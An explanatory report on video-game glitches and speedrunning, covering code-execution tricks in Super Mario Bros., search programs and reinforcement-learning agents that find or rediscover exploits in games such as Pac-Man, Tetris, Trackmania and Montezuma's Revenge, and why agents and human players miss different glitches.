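When news of the discovery spread in April 2026, Kotaku and Time Extension wrote about the original *Super Mario Bros.* without mentioning the disk version. HotHardware wrote that the glitches in both the original and *The Lost Levels* work only on the Famicom Disk System or in emulators, and the makers' notes support this. HotHardware's explanation that the cartridge version's memory is harder to rewrite fits only the original game, because the *Lost Levels* method doesn't change the program.

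The 2026 run is the first to use ACE in the original without swapping games. Kotaku also wrote that nobody had used ACE in the original before, but OnehundredthCoin had done so on the cartridge version about two years earlier. He explained on TASVideos that he used *Super Mario Bros. 3* to put instructions in memory, then swapped the games while the machine was running.

| Game and version | Known ACE method |
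|---|---|
| *The Lost Levels*, disk | Long firebar in World 8-4 |
| *All Night Nippon Super Mario Bros.*, disk | Long firebar in World 8-4 |
| *Super Mario Bros.*, disk | Two Bowsers in World -1, then a power-up after a reset |
| *Super Mario Bros.*, cartridge | Only by swapping from *Super Mario Bros. 3* |
| *Vs. Super Mario Bros.*, arcade | None, although it has the same fault |

LuigiSidekick's crash shows that the Switch copy of *The Lost Levels* also has the fault, but not that the full method works there, since Nintendo's emulator closed the game when it crashed.

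Even with the right disk, the method for the original game doesn't always work on a real console, though Kosmic got it to work at least three times on his own. When the player switches the console on, the clocks of the processor and the PPU line up in one of four ways, and in one of these the processor reads the wrong value from the PPU. Other small timing differences also affect the result, and Kosmic's console behaved differently from those OnehundredthCoin owned. Consoles with an early version of the PPU, revision E or older, can't read the necessary value at all.

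## What happens when speedrunners use search programs themselves?

OnehundredthCoin's test of all 256 values of one byte in *Super Mario Bros.* was a small automated search within a human investigation. Other speedrunners have run search programs for weeks. Cook and colleagues nevertheless write that tool-assisted speedruns (TAS) are "not guided by AI search", because people make and adjust them by hand.

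This description fits many runs, but not those that come from search programs. Cook and colleagues count a well-known *Mario* bot that uses A*, a standard search method, as game AI, so by their own usage any such run is a counterexample. The description could still be true if "AI" meant only programs that learn, since most of the programs speedrunners use don't.

### Why programs can't try everything

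Brute force, or trying every possible input, is as hopeless in *Super Mario 64* as on Nintendo's older console. A TASVideos contributor counted 16,384 button combinations per frame and concluded, "Brute forcing just isn't possible".

Even with a single button, which the player can press or not on each of 30 frames, there are 2³⁰ possible sequences, more than a billion. TASVideos' *Brute-force script for short, well-defined goals* argues that most of them are absurd because they press and release the button many times to little effect. If the user tells the program that Mario needs to jump at most once, it only has to decide when to press the button and when to release it, which leaves 30 × 31 / 2 + 1 = 466 possibilities.

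A program can also stop testing a sequence early. In TASVideos' *Lua Brute Force Bot*, a player shared a script for the boxing game *Punch-Out!!* that uses a method called branch and bound. The script calculates the best result a partial sequence could still lead to, and drops the sequence if another has already done better. That calculation requires knowledge of the game's rules, and the player suspected that any brute-force technique would have to be very specific to one game.

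### *Super Mario 64* without the A button

Pressing A makes Mario jump, and some players try to finish *Super Mario 64* with as few presses as possible. Marbler was the first to finish it live with none, in 86 hours and 48 minutes, according to Automaton's *Super Mario 64 was just beaten without pressing the A button*. Marbler used the Wii version and probably spent most of that time waiting for its slowly rising platforms. Collecting all 120 stars still took at least 13 presses in October 2023, as Bailey reported in *After 7 years, the most infamous meme*.

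Players made much of the progress by hand. Rock Paper Shotgun's *How Tool-Assisted Speedrunning Reveals The Inner-Life Of Video Games* describes a leading player, Scott, known online as pannenkoek2012, who could spend up to 12 hours on a single movement, often to save one button press. Tyler Kehne, a programmer, joined the effort and discovered what players call parallel universes.

These exist because the game stores Mario's position as a number with a fractional part, but cuts it down to a 16-bit whole number when it checks for the floor beneath him. A 16-bit number has only 65,536 possible values, so positions outside that range wrap around. If Mario moves 65,536 units from his place in the level, the game finds the same floor under him. There are no walls or objects out there, so he can cross a level very quickly and then return to the real one to pick up a star.

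The notes to a 2026 run on TASVideos explain this and more than a dozen other tricks. Dozens of people contributed to the run, which collects all 120 stars in about 1 hour and 14 minutes, over seven minutes faster than the previous run, from 2012. The run doesn't limit presses of A, so Mario can reach a parallel universe by making long jumps backwards. Each jump multiplies his speed by 1.5, and the game caps his forward speed but not his backward speed. If he lost no speed between jumps, 28 jumps would multiply his speed by 1.5²⁸, or about 85,000.

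Another trick resembles the tether glitch in *Solar Jetman*. If Mario grabs a walking bomb on the exact frame it explodes, the game keeps treating him as holding whatever is in the bomb's memory slot. When the game loads a star into that slot, the star appears in his hands.

The notes explain how the main tricks work and don't mention a search program, so this run mostly supports Cook and colleagues. But some *Super Mario 64* players do use search programs. *Wafel*, a tool for making tool-assisted speedruns of the game, lets a script save the game's state and advance it frame by frame, which its makers intended to help with brute forcing. Users of *sm64 bruteforcers*, a collection of search programs, set the starting state and other conditions in a file. One program has "gwk" in its name, players' abbreviation for a glitchy wall kick, which is a jump off a wall where Mario normally couldn't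 make one. If the program is meant to search for these kicks, players already knew the glitch and wanted to find inputs that would trigger it.

In a thread on TASVideos, a player called RSw wrote that a program called Scattershot had "absolutely rolled TASers" in Whomp's Fortress, one of the game's levels, and linked to a video. Alyosha, an experienced TAS author who also writes emulator code, thought it was crazy that a bot could optimise this game.

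The thread doesn't describe how Scattershot searches. It may work much like Go-Explore, which returned to stored save states and pressed random buttons from there. RSw's post shows that the program could move through a level better than people who had studied it for years, but not that it found a new glitch or saved an A press. RSw also helped make the 120-star run, so that run may include some of Scattershot's work, although the notes don't mention the program.

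### A month of *Pac-Man*

JaffarPlus, a search program by the TAS author eien86, is much better documented. In 2025, eien86 held a contest for the highest score in five minutes of *Pac-Man Championship Edition* on Nintendo's 1980s console. In *Submission #10252*, eien86 (2026) reports that the program's attempt beat none of the human entries.

The search program had chased immediate points, such as those for catching ghosts. Pellets earn less at first, but eating them early speeds up the game, brings more valuable fruit and produces more of the special pellets that let Pac-Man eat ghosts. eien86 believed that one contestant, Twisted_Eye, had understood this. Twisted_Eye fell far behind the other leading player, WarHippy, and caught up only near the end.

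So eien86 gave the program extra credit for pellets and fruit, to combine the two players' strategies, and ran it for almost 30 days on a machine with 192 processor cores. The program loaded a state, changed the input and advanced the game, repeating these steps roughly 3.5 million times a second and about nine trillion times in total. The search used around $200 of electricity and passed 750,000 points. WarHippy then spotted a few oversights and reworked much of the route using Twisted_Eye's ideas, which raised the score to 772,900.

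Nine trillion attempts cover very little of the game. Even with only two choices per frame, they would be enough to try every sequence for just 42 frames, or 0.7 seconds. The program could store about 142 million states, so it must have discarded nearly everything it reached, presumably using the scoring rule to decide what to keep. Under the original rule, it would have discarded the openings of the best games before their advantage showed. Chrabaszcz and colleagues had suggested a similar weakness in reinforcement learning when discussing the *Q\*bert* bug.

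nymx, the TASVideos judge who accepted the run, called this the kind of strategy that only a bot can deliver and thought people who tried to copy it would get lost. That is probably true of the exact route, but the idea of eating pellets first came from a person, and the program did not find it until eien86 changed the rule.

In other JaffarPlus runs, people supplied even more of the answer. eien86 had submitted a run of one level of the original *Pac-Man* in the belief that its route was the fastest, only to learn that a player called Randil had already made a much faster one. For the next attempt, described on TASVideos, eien86 copied Randil's order for eating the pellets into the program's reward:

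r = 1,000 × (pellets eaten in the right order) − (distance to the next pellet)

The distance is the horizontal gap plus the vertical gap. If Pac-Man has eaten 12 pellets in order and the next pellet is 5 units away, r is 11,995. Eating a pellet out of order earns nothing, so the program could only look for the best way to carry out Randil's plan.

In the Atari game *Frogger*, Alyosha found that starting two frames later made the first stages easier to finish quickly, and suggested that an exhaustive search might improve the rest. Then eien86 used JaffarPlus to look for a better solution to the whole game.

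Searching the game itself can also test what people believe about it. In *Arkanoid*, where the player bounces a ball at bricks, Chef Stef had used a simulation of the game to plan a run of 11 minutes and 11.18 seconds. JaffarPlus produced a different solution after about 2.5 trillion attempts. A commenter on TASVideos couldn't see why the methods should disagree unless the simulation made an unjustified assumption, and asked whether the ball really had exactly eight possible angles. A later JaffarPlus run took 10 minutes and 56.12 seconds. Its author still saw the methods as complementary and thought together they might find the fastest possible run.

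### A search that made a trick easier for people

Programs can also find sequences that a person can perform. Late in *Super Metroid*, the player fights a boss called Mother Brain, whose neck moves chaotically in response to the player's vertical movement. The neck's position during a cutscene can lengthen or shorten the run by about seven seconds. TAS authors had found a good movement pattern through much trial and error, but the best pattern people could perform was several seconds slower.

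A programmer explained on Hacker News how using a search program together with speedrunners led to a pattern that people can perform and that matches the old tool-assisted speedrun (TAS), plus a new TAS pattern that saves another 41 frames. Somebody had to judge which movements a person could manage, and presumably the speedrunners helped with this.

### How *Tetris* players reached the crash

In the summer of 2021, programmer Greg Cannon posted a video of StackRabbit, a program that plays *Tetris* on Nintendo's 1980s console. Such programs typically search the places where a piece could land and rate the resulting stack. *Applying Artificial Intelligence to Nintendo Tetris* describes another program that plays the same game this way. StackRabbit responds to pieces as they appear, according to Nintendo Life (2022), but has no limits on its reaction time or on how fast it can press buttons.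 Before the game crashed, StackRabbit reached level 237 and scored 102,252,920 points in about 65 minutes, Gizmodo reported. At the time, only some people had got past level 29.

Fortune (2024) was only partly right to credit StackRabbit with helping to map out where players might meet the crash. The video used a version of the game with altered scoring code, and biggieblog's *Celebrating the first NES Tetris game crash* explains that this misled players about the crash for a long time. The original game never shows a score above 999,999, so the alteration made StackRabbit's real total visible. However, the crash comes from how the original code adds up points.

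That code calculates points by repeated addition instead of multiplication. Clearing one line on level 99 is worth 4,000 points, which the game awards by adding 40 points 100 times. On level 155, it adds them 156 times. If the score is already at its limit, each addition also resets it to 999,999. Single lines take the longest to process because only they change the last two digits of the score, which have their own byte in memory.

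From level 155, this can take so long that the screen-drawing code starts before the rest of the game has finished. That code relies on the game being at a known point, so the interruption can crash the game. The *Solar Jetman* glitch also depends on an interruption at the wrong moment.

The explanation, which biggieblog credits to HydrantDude, gives players an exact target, because entering level 155 by clearing a single line always crashes the original game. Most later opportunities work only some of the time. On 21 December 2023, a 13-year-old player called Blue Scuti entered the level by clearing three lines and missed the certain crash. Two levels later, Scuti cleared a single line and the game froze, the first time a person had reached this crash.

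StackRabbit had also helped players prepare for the strange colours of the later levels. From level 138, the game picks the colours of the pieces from the wrong part of its memory. It subtracts 10 from the level number and gets 128, but reads this as −128 because of how it stores the result. Some colours are so dark that the pieces are hard to see against the black background. Cannon's video showed many of these colour schemes before players had reached them, and players adopted its names, including "Dusk" and "Charcoal". People who hoped to reach the crash practised on the darkest levels or adjusted their screens.

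A TAS had the same problem with altered code. In *Submission #7624*, m_riss took 1 hour and 10 minutes to crash a version of *Tetris* with a changed score counter. A judge noted that the same inputs would have crashed the original about halfway through. *Submission #10117* (janus, December 2025) crashed the unmodified game in 34 minutes and 6 seconds. Its file lists 9,582 re-records, or returns to an earlier moment to change the input. JaffarPlus needed trillions for a five-minute run, so the much lower count suggests that janus worked by hand.

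A console can also fail because of heat or a knock, so a crash alone would not have shown players that *Tetris* itself was at fault. biggieblog's *Looking Beyond the NES Tetris Game Crash* describes a hardware fault that sent one of Jonas Neubauer's games directly to the winning screen. To tell such accidents from a fault in *Tetris*, players had to work out what the code did.

### Whose discovery is it?

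An experiment by Cook and colleagues shows how much a search can depend on the people who set it up. They had a program play random inputs in a modified copy of *Celeste Tech Training*, a game that teaches speedrunning techniques. The program rediscovered the spike jump after a short series of attempts. Spikes in this game kill the character only if she is moving towards them, so she can jump up through them from below, touch the floor and dash across the gap.

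But the researchers had chosen a level for practising that jump and restarted every attempt there. They also let the program add inputs only on every fifth frame, which made the search smaller. They acknowledge that rediscovering a known glitch is different from glitch hunting. To find another way across, they would have to rule out the spike jump, which is hard because a player can time it in many ways. They suggest rewarding only faster crossings, or giving the program situations that nobody knows how to beat.

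TAS authors make similar choices when they pick a goal, a starting point and a measure of progress. They often already know the route or the glitch and use the program to find precise inputs. None of the runs described here clearly shows a program finding a glitch that no player knew, so they are much better evidence that search can improve a plan than that it can discover a glitch.

They also make it hard to treat speedruns as a record of what people can find without machines. The *Pac-Man Championship Edition* score depended on two players' strategies, a month of computation and further work by one of the players, so calling it a human or a machine achievement would leave out most of how it was produced. To compare people with learning agents, we need to know who or what produced each part of a run, but a finished TAS contains only the inputs.

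## Have agents and humans found the same glitches independently, and what would that show?

Agents and people have probably found at least one glitch independently, the treasure room curse in *Montezuma's Revenge*, which lets the player collect gems in one room forever. In most other apparent cases, they found different glitches that look alike, or the people who set up the agent had already steered it towards the trick.

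### What counts as an independent discovery

An agent and a human have found the same glitch only if they found the same mistake in the same program. Box surfing in hide-and-seek and prop flying in *Half-Life 2* depend on similar mistakes in two unrelated physics engines, so they are not the same glitch.

A glitch was found independently only if neither side learned it from the other. People might pick it up from a forum post or a video. An agent can get help in less obvious ways. It may train on a recording of someone doing the trick, or its designers may reward it for the trick or start it in a place where there is little else to do. A language model may also have read about the glitch during training.

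Information can also pass from agents to people. Kotaku reported that players had reproduced the *Q\*bert* agent's blinking pyramid in tool-assisted runs. They had already seen what the agent did, so they did not discover the bug independently. The only people who might have done so are the two players who remembered running into it years earlier, and they came forward only after the news.

### Two bugs in Atari games

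The treasure room curse meets both conditions about as well as old records allow. The Atari Compendium credits the trick to Enrique Rodriguez, a player, and the Go-Explore program reached it by pressing random buttons, with no human recording to copy.

Rodriguez and the program produced the same effect in the same room of the same Atari 2600 game, though nobody has confirmed from the game's code that they triggered the same fault. Players are very unlikely to have learned of the bug from the program, because they had named it before the researchers wrote about it.

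The second candidate is the *Q\*bert* agent's jump off the left side of the pyramid, the mirror image of a jump to the right that players already knew. The agent had never seen a person play and learned only from the score. If the same coding mistake causes both jumps, this is also an independent discovery. A shared cause seems likely, but nobody appears to have published an explanation of the code.

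### Random inputs and the spike jump

Cook and colleagues knew exactly what help their program had when it rediscovered the spike jump in *Celeste Tech Training*, because they had set everything up themselves. The game runs on PICO-8, which imitates a fictional old-fashioned console. The researchers' program generated a random list of button presses, used Celia, an existing tool for making tool-assisted speedruns of PICO-8 games, to play it back, and scored the result.

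The program learned nothing from one attempt to the next, yet it needed only a short series of runs. The researchers don't say how many.

The trick takes only a few correct inputs. The character dashes up through the spikes, touches the floor to regain the dash, then jumps and dashes again across the gap.

PICO-8 has six buttons, which gives 2⁶ = 64 combinations. If the program could choose a new combination on every frame, there would be 64³⁰, or about 10⁵⁴, possible lists for 30 frames. It added inputs only on every fifth frame, so it made six choices instead of 30, which gives 64⁶, or about 69 billion, possible lists. A short series of runs could not come close to covering that many, so a fairly large share of the lists must have worked. This is plausible because the jump works with many different timings, even with useless button presses mixed in.

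The test level was built around this jump, which also made it much easier to find. The researchers knew that a solution existed, because they had programmed the jump by hand in an earlier version of their software. This kind of rediscovery is not glitch hunting, as Cook and colleagues acknowledge, because a glitch hunter doesn't know in advance that there is anything to find.

The researchers also searched three unmodified PICO-8 games with a program that looked for unfamiliar situations. The search produced runs that Celia could play, but the researchers reported no glitches. This was mainly a test of the software, so we can infer little from it about what a longer search would find.

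### Learned drivers in *Trackmania*

*Trackmania* is a series of racing games in which many people compete for the best time on the same tracks. Players have worked out numerous tricks with the cars' physics, and several hobbyists have trained agents to drive. If agents often rediscovered human tricks, we might expect to see examples in these games.

Hall of Dreams' *Trackmania I*, a history of these projects up to early 2024, describes how the YouTuber Yosh taught an agent the neo-slide, which keeps a car's momentum through a corner even at low speed. The driver steers fully, lets go briefly, then steers again while braking. Yosh realised that the agent had almost certainly done this by accident during hundreds of hours of driving. But a badly executed neo-slide is slower than not attempting one, so training did not reward the agent for repeating it.

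Yosh gave the agent a large reward for every neo-slide, whether or not it helped. Once the agent could do them well, Yosh removed the reward, and the agent gradually stopped using them where they didn't save time. The agent learned for itself where to use the trick, but Yosh had used the reward to get it to learn the trick in the first place. The Drive's *This AI-Driven Trackmania Bot Can't Be Beat* reported that Yosh had also started by having the program shadow Yosh's own best run.

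A rough calculation shows why such help matters. Linesight's *Getting started*, a guide to another *Trackmania* project, explains that its agent finds improvements by taking a random action 3 percent of the time. Suppose an agent chooses among 12 actions, 20 times a second, and a trick requires three particular actions in a row that it would not otherwise choose. The chance that they all come up at random, starting from any given moment, is

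(0.03 / 12)³ ≈ 1 in 64 million

which works out at about 37 days of driving per success. Training programs run the game much faster than real time, so this would happen occasionally, but one clumsy success among millions of actions would be easy to lose.

Agents act more randomly early in training. Rulka's *Configuration Guide*, which documents a modified version of Linesight, gives a schedule in which all actions are random at first and 3 percent are random after three million frames. But an agent that has barely learned to drive is also slow. In a speedslide, another human trick, the player slides the car slightly sideways to gain speed. According to Hall of Dreams, this gains nothing below a speed of 400, so the trick is of little use during the period when the agent experiments most.

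Yosh gave an agent even more direct help with the noseboost, in which a car gains speed while balanced on its nose. In *AI learns to exploit a glitch in Trackmania*, Yosh calls the noseboost the hardest technique in the game and describes trying to teach it to an agent. The training maps put the car on its nose, using a set-up inspired by an existing map. Yosh credits makers of tool-assisted speedruns with discovering the trick in 2021. The agent's learning is impressive, but people who already knew the glitch gave it both the goal and the starting position.

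A later race suggests that agents may not find the noseboost without such help. After more than 400 hours of training, another of Yosh's agents beat the human record of 23.79 seconds on A01, the game's first track, by 0.04 seconds, according to Dexerto's *YouTuber uses AI to shatter Trackmania’s untouchable record*. But a tool-assisted run of the same track, which Yosh showed in the noseboost video, takes 17.61 seconds. That run is probably six seconds faster because it uses the noseboost. If so, the agent beat the human record without learning a glitch that people using tools already knew.

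The same agent may have rediscovered speedslides. The human record on A01 required two of them, both barely possible at the speeds the car reaches, so an agent that beat the record probably used them too. The discovery would be independent only if Yosh had neither rewarded nor demonstrated speedslides. Players also treat speedslides and neo-slides as ordinary driving techniques, and these techniques may not depend on a fault in the game.

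#### What Linesight's agent had to work with

Linesight's agent is the strongest candidate for independent discovery because its basic reward has no term for any trick. Linesight reports that the agent beat ten of twelve world records on official tracks. In the version Hall of Dreams describes, the agent receives a small grey image of the screen, and its reward depends on how far it will travel along a reference path in the next seven seconds.

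Rulka gives the numbers for its own default reward. If the car advances d metres along the path in t seconds, it earns

0.01d − 1.2t

On a path of fixed length, the first part of the reward is the same for every completed race, so the agent can earn more only by finishing sooner. Saving a tenth of a second adds 0.12 points, whether the agent does it with a glitch or by taking a corner better.

However, Rulka also has optional rewards for speedslides and neo-slides. They are off by default, but anyone claiming that an agent discovered these tricks independently has to check the settings for that run. Rulka's *Engineered rewards (speedslide, neoslide)* compares two runs on A01, one with small rewards for both tricks and one without. After four hours, the best times were 24.94 seconds with the rewards and 24.53 without. The agent with the rewards also took 19.4 minutes to finish its first test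 race, compared with 8.3 minutes for the other. When the developers gave an already trained agent rewards ten times as large, it stopped finishing test races.

Each setting was run only once, so luck could explain the smaller differences. But the results show that rewarding a trick does not always help, and an agent rewarded for a trick can't be said to have found it unaided. The results don't show whether the agent trained without the rewards learned to speedslide, since its time was still well short of the human record.

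A fast time doesn't show which trick was used, either. On *ESL-Hockolicious*, a track from 2008, Linesight's agent reached 54.06 seconds after 80 hours of training at nine times normal speed, a time human players took six years to reach. To find out whether the agent had rediscovered their methods, someone would have to compare its inputs with theirs corner by corner.

Shortcuts may offer a better test. Marshall's *AI - The Death of Human Discovery In Speedrunning?* describes a Linesight video in which the agent discovered, within hours, shortcuts that had taken players up to 20 years to find. On the track A02, it also found a faster route and beat a six-year-old record. This account is second-hand, and a shortcut may not involve a glitch.

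The shortcuts count as independent discoveries only if the reference path went the long way round. If a person had drawn it through a shortcut, the reward would have led the agent there. The path can come directly from human play, as in TMRL, an earlier project that used one recorded human run. Even if the path went the long way round, the A02 route would not count if it was new to players, because then only the agent had found it.

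### What a match says about the glitch

The sociologist Robert Merton argued in *Singletons and Multiples in Scientific Discovery* (1961) that it is normal in science for several people to make the same discovery independently. He thought many discoveries with only one known discoverer would have had a second if the first had not announced the result. On this account, a discovery becomes likely once the necessary knowledge and tools are available and enough people are working on the problem.

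A game's glitches are present from its release, and any player can enter the inputs that trigger them. Scientists who make the same discovery have often read the same books and had similar training, but Rodriguez and Go-Explore had little in common except the game. They most likely found the same bug because it was easy to find.

The instructions for the treasure room curse support this. Every player who completes a level passes through the room, and once there only has to keep pushing against one side until the music stops. The spike jump was also easy to reach, at least from the researchers' test level.

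Agents and humans will also keep using a glitch only if it helps them. The treasure room curse and the *Q\*bert* jump both help a player get a high score, which was also the agents' goal. Glitches that both find independently are therefore likely to be easy to trigger and to raise the score a lot. We should expect less overlap among glitches that add no points, even easy ones, because an agent isn't rewarded for repeating them.

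A match doesn't show that the agent and the human reasoned in the same way. Cook and colleagues' random program did not reason, yet it found a trick that people teach in a tutorial. A player who understands that spikes check the direction of movement can look for other places to use the trick, but the program had only a list of button presses that worked from one starting point.

Merton's idea that many discoveries credited to one person were also made by others applies to glitches that only an agent seems to have found. In *Montezuma's Revenge*, a tree search found a way to earn points by touching a platform with a key, and no earlier report has surfaced. Players have less reason than scientists to report what they find, and one who lost a key and gained a few points might not mention it. People probably found some of the glitches that seem unique to agents, then forgot about them.

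### Could the overlap tell us how many glitches are left?

Biologists estimate the number of fish in a lake by catching some, marking them and letting them go. They then catch a second batch and see how many have marks. If half of the second batch has marks, the first batch was probably about half of all the fish. In principle, this method, called capture-recapture, would also work for estimating the number of glitches in a game.

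Here is an example with invented numbers. People know 200 glitches in a game, an agent finds 20, and 15 of those are among the 200. If the agent's finds are a fair sample of all N glitches, the share that people know should be about the same in the sample as in the whole game:

15 / 20 = 200 / N

N = 200 × 20 / 15 ≈ 267

Together, people and the agent have found 200 + 20 − 15 = 205 different glitches, so about 62 would remain.

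A sample of 20 is small. Even if it were unbiased, the 95 percent confidence interval for the share of glitches that people know would run from about 51 to 91 percent, so the total could be anywhere from about 219 to 393.

The bigger problem is that some glitches are easier for everyone. The agent will mostly find easy ones, which people are also likely to know. This makes the overlap too large and the estimate too low. Suppose the game really has 500 glitches, 100 of them easy and 400 hard:

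| Invented example | In the game | Known to people | Found by the agent | Expected overlap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy glitches | 100 | 80 | 18 | 14.4 |
| Hard glitches | 400 | 120 | 2 | 0.6 |
| Total | 500 | 200 | 20 | 15 |

People know 80 percent of the easy glitches, so they should know 80 percent of the agent's 18 easy finds, or 14.4. They should also know 30 percent of its 2 hard finds, or 0.6. The totals match those in the first example, but the true number of glitches is 500, not 267.

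If p is the average chance that people know a glitch, a is the average chance that the agent finds it, and c is the covariance between the two chances, the method gives roughly

N / (1 + c / (p × a))

The covariance c is positive when the glitches that are easy for people to find are also easy for the agent. In this example, p is 0.4, a is 0.04 and c is 0.014, so the estimate is 500 / 1.875 ≈ 267. If people and agents tended to find different glitches, c would be negative and the estimate would be too high.

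Estimating the easy and hard glitches separately would give the right answer here, because 80 × 18 / 14.4 = 100 and 120 × 2 / 0.6 = 400. But nobody knows which undiscovered glitches are easy. And with an expected overlap of 0.6 hard glitches, the two lists would often share none, so the estimate would require dividing by zero.

Software engineers have the same problem when they use the method in inspections. Several people check the same document or code separately, and the overlap between their lists is used to estimate how many defects remain. *A Comprehensive Evaluation of Capture-Recapture Models for Estimating Software Defect Content* (Briand, El Emam and colleagues, 2000) found that the estimates could be far too low when there were too few inspectors. It recommended a version of the method that allows for some defects being harder to find than others. Treating all human players as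 one inspector and an agent as another would give only two inspectors, too few to measure how much the difficulty varies.

Far too few game cases have been published to make a real estimate. In *Montezuma's Revenge*, search programs have found two well-described glitches, and players had a name for one of them. The formula would put the total at twice the number that players know, but one more find could change that estimate a lot.

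A reliable estimate of the overlap would require agents and humans to play the same version of one game. Researchers would also have to decide when two odd events count as the same glitch, preferably by tracing both to the code. Forward and colleagues' collection of 237 *Mario* glitches, sorted by probable cause, could be a starting point for the human side, but there is no comparable list for any agent.

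Researchers would need to train several agents in different ways and record every glitch they trigger, including those that earn no points. This would require software that can recognise a glitch, since an ordinary agent doesn't report one. Separate groups of human players would have to write down the glitches they find before they talk to each other or read a forum. That would be much easier with a newly released game than with one that people have discussed for decades.

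Cook and colleagues suggest a competition that could partly answer this question. Agents would have a limited time to find as many glitches as they can from a fixed set of known ones. This would show which human discoveries agents can also make, though the researchers note that it might not test whether agents can find entirely new kinds of glitches.

The estimate would also need to include failed attempts. In the TASVideos thread *AI learning exploits*, endrift, the main developer of OpenAI's Gym Retro software for training agents on console games, described working on getting agents to learn exploits, with "mixed" results so far. Researchers are more likely to publish a surprising glitch than a month of training that found nothing, so the published cases probably make agents look better at finding glitches than they are.

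## Why does each side miss what the other finds?

Researchers limit which buttons an agent can press, how often it can act and how long it can play, and each limit prevents it from finding some glitches. Even without these limits, an agent rarely completes a long trick by chance, because the early steps usually earn no reward. People miss different glitches, mostly because of what they expect a game to be and what they want from it.

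### Menus, buttons and frames

In speedruns of the horror game *Resident Evil 7*, players open the graphics settings several times to change the maximum number of frames per second. Cook and colleagues, who give this example, knew of no game-playing agent that had ever had access to a game's settings. An agent without that access can't discover glitches that depend on changing them.

Agents also tend to get fewer buttons than people. The *Sonic* benchmark in *Gotta Learn Fast* uses games for a console whose controller has 12 buttons, which allows 4,096 combinations. The researchers considered only eight of these combinations essential, and their main agents could choose from seven, with no option to press nothing. None of the seven includes the Start button, so these agents could not have found a glitch like the one in *Trip World*, where pausing on the right frames stops the character from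 slowing down. They also couldn't press opposite directions together, an input that puts the character in the wrong place in *Jungle Hunt* and *Beetlejuice*.

Agents are also limited by timing. *Super Mario Bros.* runs at 59.97 frames per second, but agents in the *Mario* AI competition made only 25 decisions per second, about one every 2.4 frames. Such an agent can't change its input on two consecutive frames, and it can change it on a particular frame only if a decision falls there. The *Sonic* agents, with a frame skip of four, made 15 decisions per second. They would have made three decisions in the 12 frames of controller input that the code-execution method for *Super Mario Bros.* uses.

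Some benchmarks also add random delays. In the *Sonic* benchmark, each new action has a 25 percent chance of arriving one frame late. A trick with ten exactly timed actions would work in 0.75¹⁰, or about 5.6 percent, of attempts, even if the agent chose every action perfectly. *Revisiting the Arcade Learning Environment* (2017) recommends similar randomness for Atari games. The randomness makes the games a better test of skill, but it also makes the fixed input sequences that tool-assisted speedruns use to perform glitches less reliable.

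An episode in the *Sonic* benchmark ends after about five minutes, or sooner if the agent finishes the level or loses a life. In the Wii version of *Super Mario 64*, the slowly rising platforms take about three days to become useful, so an agent with five-minute episodes would never use them. Ending an episode at the first death also rules out tricks that require dying, such as the deliberate deaths agents learned in *Road Runner*. Toromanoff and colleagues note that several well-known Atari agents trained this way, which can help an agent learn to stay alive. Like *Revisiting the Arcade Learning Environment*, they recommend ending an episode only when the game is over.

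When a *Sonic* episode ends, the benchmark loads the original save state, which erases any changes the agent made to the game's memory. The code-execution method for *Super Mario Bros.* would fail under this setup because it relies on an altered instruction that survives a reset.

Researchers have good reason to set such limits, since a smaller set of choices is much easier to search. An agent making ten choices in a row has about 10³⁶ possible sequences if it can use all 4,096 button combinations, but only about a billion if it is limited to eight. The limit makes some glitches impossible to reach, but it gives the agent a better chance of finding the rest.

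### Long chains of exact choices

Suppose an agent has six actions and a glitch requires one particular sequence of them. If the agent chooses at random, its chance of getting the whole sequence right is 1/6 multiplied by itself once for each choice:

- 10 choices: (1/6)¹⁰, or about 1 in 60 million
- 20 choices: (1/6)²⁰, or about 1 in 3.7 quadrillion

An agent with a frame skip of four makes 250 million decisions in a billion frames, or about 193 days of continuous play. If the glitch can start at any moment, every decision begins a new attempt, so the agent should complete the ten-choice sequence about four times. Its chance of completing the 20-choice sequence at least once in that time is about 1 in 15 million.

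Most glitches also work only in a particular place. If the ten choices work only at the start of an episode that lasts 4,500 decisions, a billion frames contain fewer than 56,000 attempts, and the chance of even one success is about 1 in 1,100.

Many tricks allow more room for error than this. If any two of the six actions would work at each step, a random agent gets ten choices right about once in 3¹⁰ = 59,049 attempts. The calculation also applies only to an agent that keeps acting at random, whereas training soon makes an agent favour actions that have already earned points. This makes it more likely to find glitches that lie close to good play and less likely to find others.

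Save states can make a long sequence far easier to find. If a program can recognise a correct choice and save the game right after it, it needs only six attempts on average to find the next one. Twenty choices then take 20 × 6 = 120 attempts, because the program adds up the cost of each choice instead of multiplying the odds. Even a few save states help enormously:

| Choices between save states | Average attempts to find all 20 choices |
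|---|---|
| 20 (no save states on the way) | 6²⁰ ≈ 3.7 quadrillion |
| 10 | 2 × 6¹⁰ ≈ 121 million |
| 5 | 4 × 6⁵ = 31,104 |
| 1 | 20 × 6 = 120 |

Rewards along the way have a similar effect. An agent that earns a reward for each correct choice can learn the first before it has to find the second. Without save states, it has to replay everything it has learned on each attempt, so 20 choices take about 6 × (1 + 2 + … + 20) = 1,260 decisions if it learns each one from a single success. That is still tiny compared with 3.7 quadrillion. The total grows with roughly the square of the number of choices, as in Salimans and Chen's toy problem.

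But someone has to specify which moments the program should save or reward, and nobody can do that for an undiscovered glitch. In the *Lost Levels* crash, an early step fills an unused byte of memory, which changes neither the picture nor the score. Go-Explore compares shrunken images of the screen, so it would treat the game before and after that step as the same place and would normally discard the later version. A program that compared the whole memory would keep that version, along with a huge number of others that differed only in the value of a timer. Glitch hunters knew that the byte mattered because they had traced the crash through the code.

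A reward can also steer an agent away from something useful. In one *Sonic* level, the player has to go back to the left, and an average player takes 20 to 30 seconds to start gaining ground again. The benchmark takes away points for moving left, so the researchers changed their agents' reward to count only new progress to the right. That removed the penalty but still gave the agents no hint about when to turn back.

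Agents can have trouble noticing that speed is rewarded. The *Sonic* benchmark gives up to 1,000 points for finishing a level quickly, but the researchers warn that agents may be unable to use a bonus that comes at the end. With the usual discount of 1 percent per step, a 1,000-point bonus 100 seconds away counts for less than a thousandth of a point. An agent that takes the first step of a time-saving glitch could therefore have almost no incentive to repeat it.

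Limiting every reward to between −1 and 1 causes a different problem by shrinking large bonuses. Toromanoff and colleagues found that their agent learned to avoid strikes and spares in *Bowling* because it earned more by knocking down the pins one at a time. It would likewise undervalue a glitch that gave one large bonus.

### What people expect from a game

In *Investigating Human Priors for Playing Video Games*, Dubey, Agrawal and colleagues (2018) measured how much people rely on what they already know when they play an unfamiliar game. They built a small platform game in which the player avoids enemies and spikes, fetches a key and takes it to a door. They then changed how the game looked but kept the layout and the shortest solution the same.

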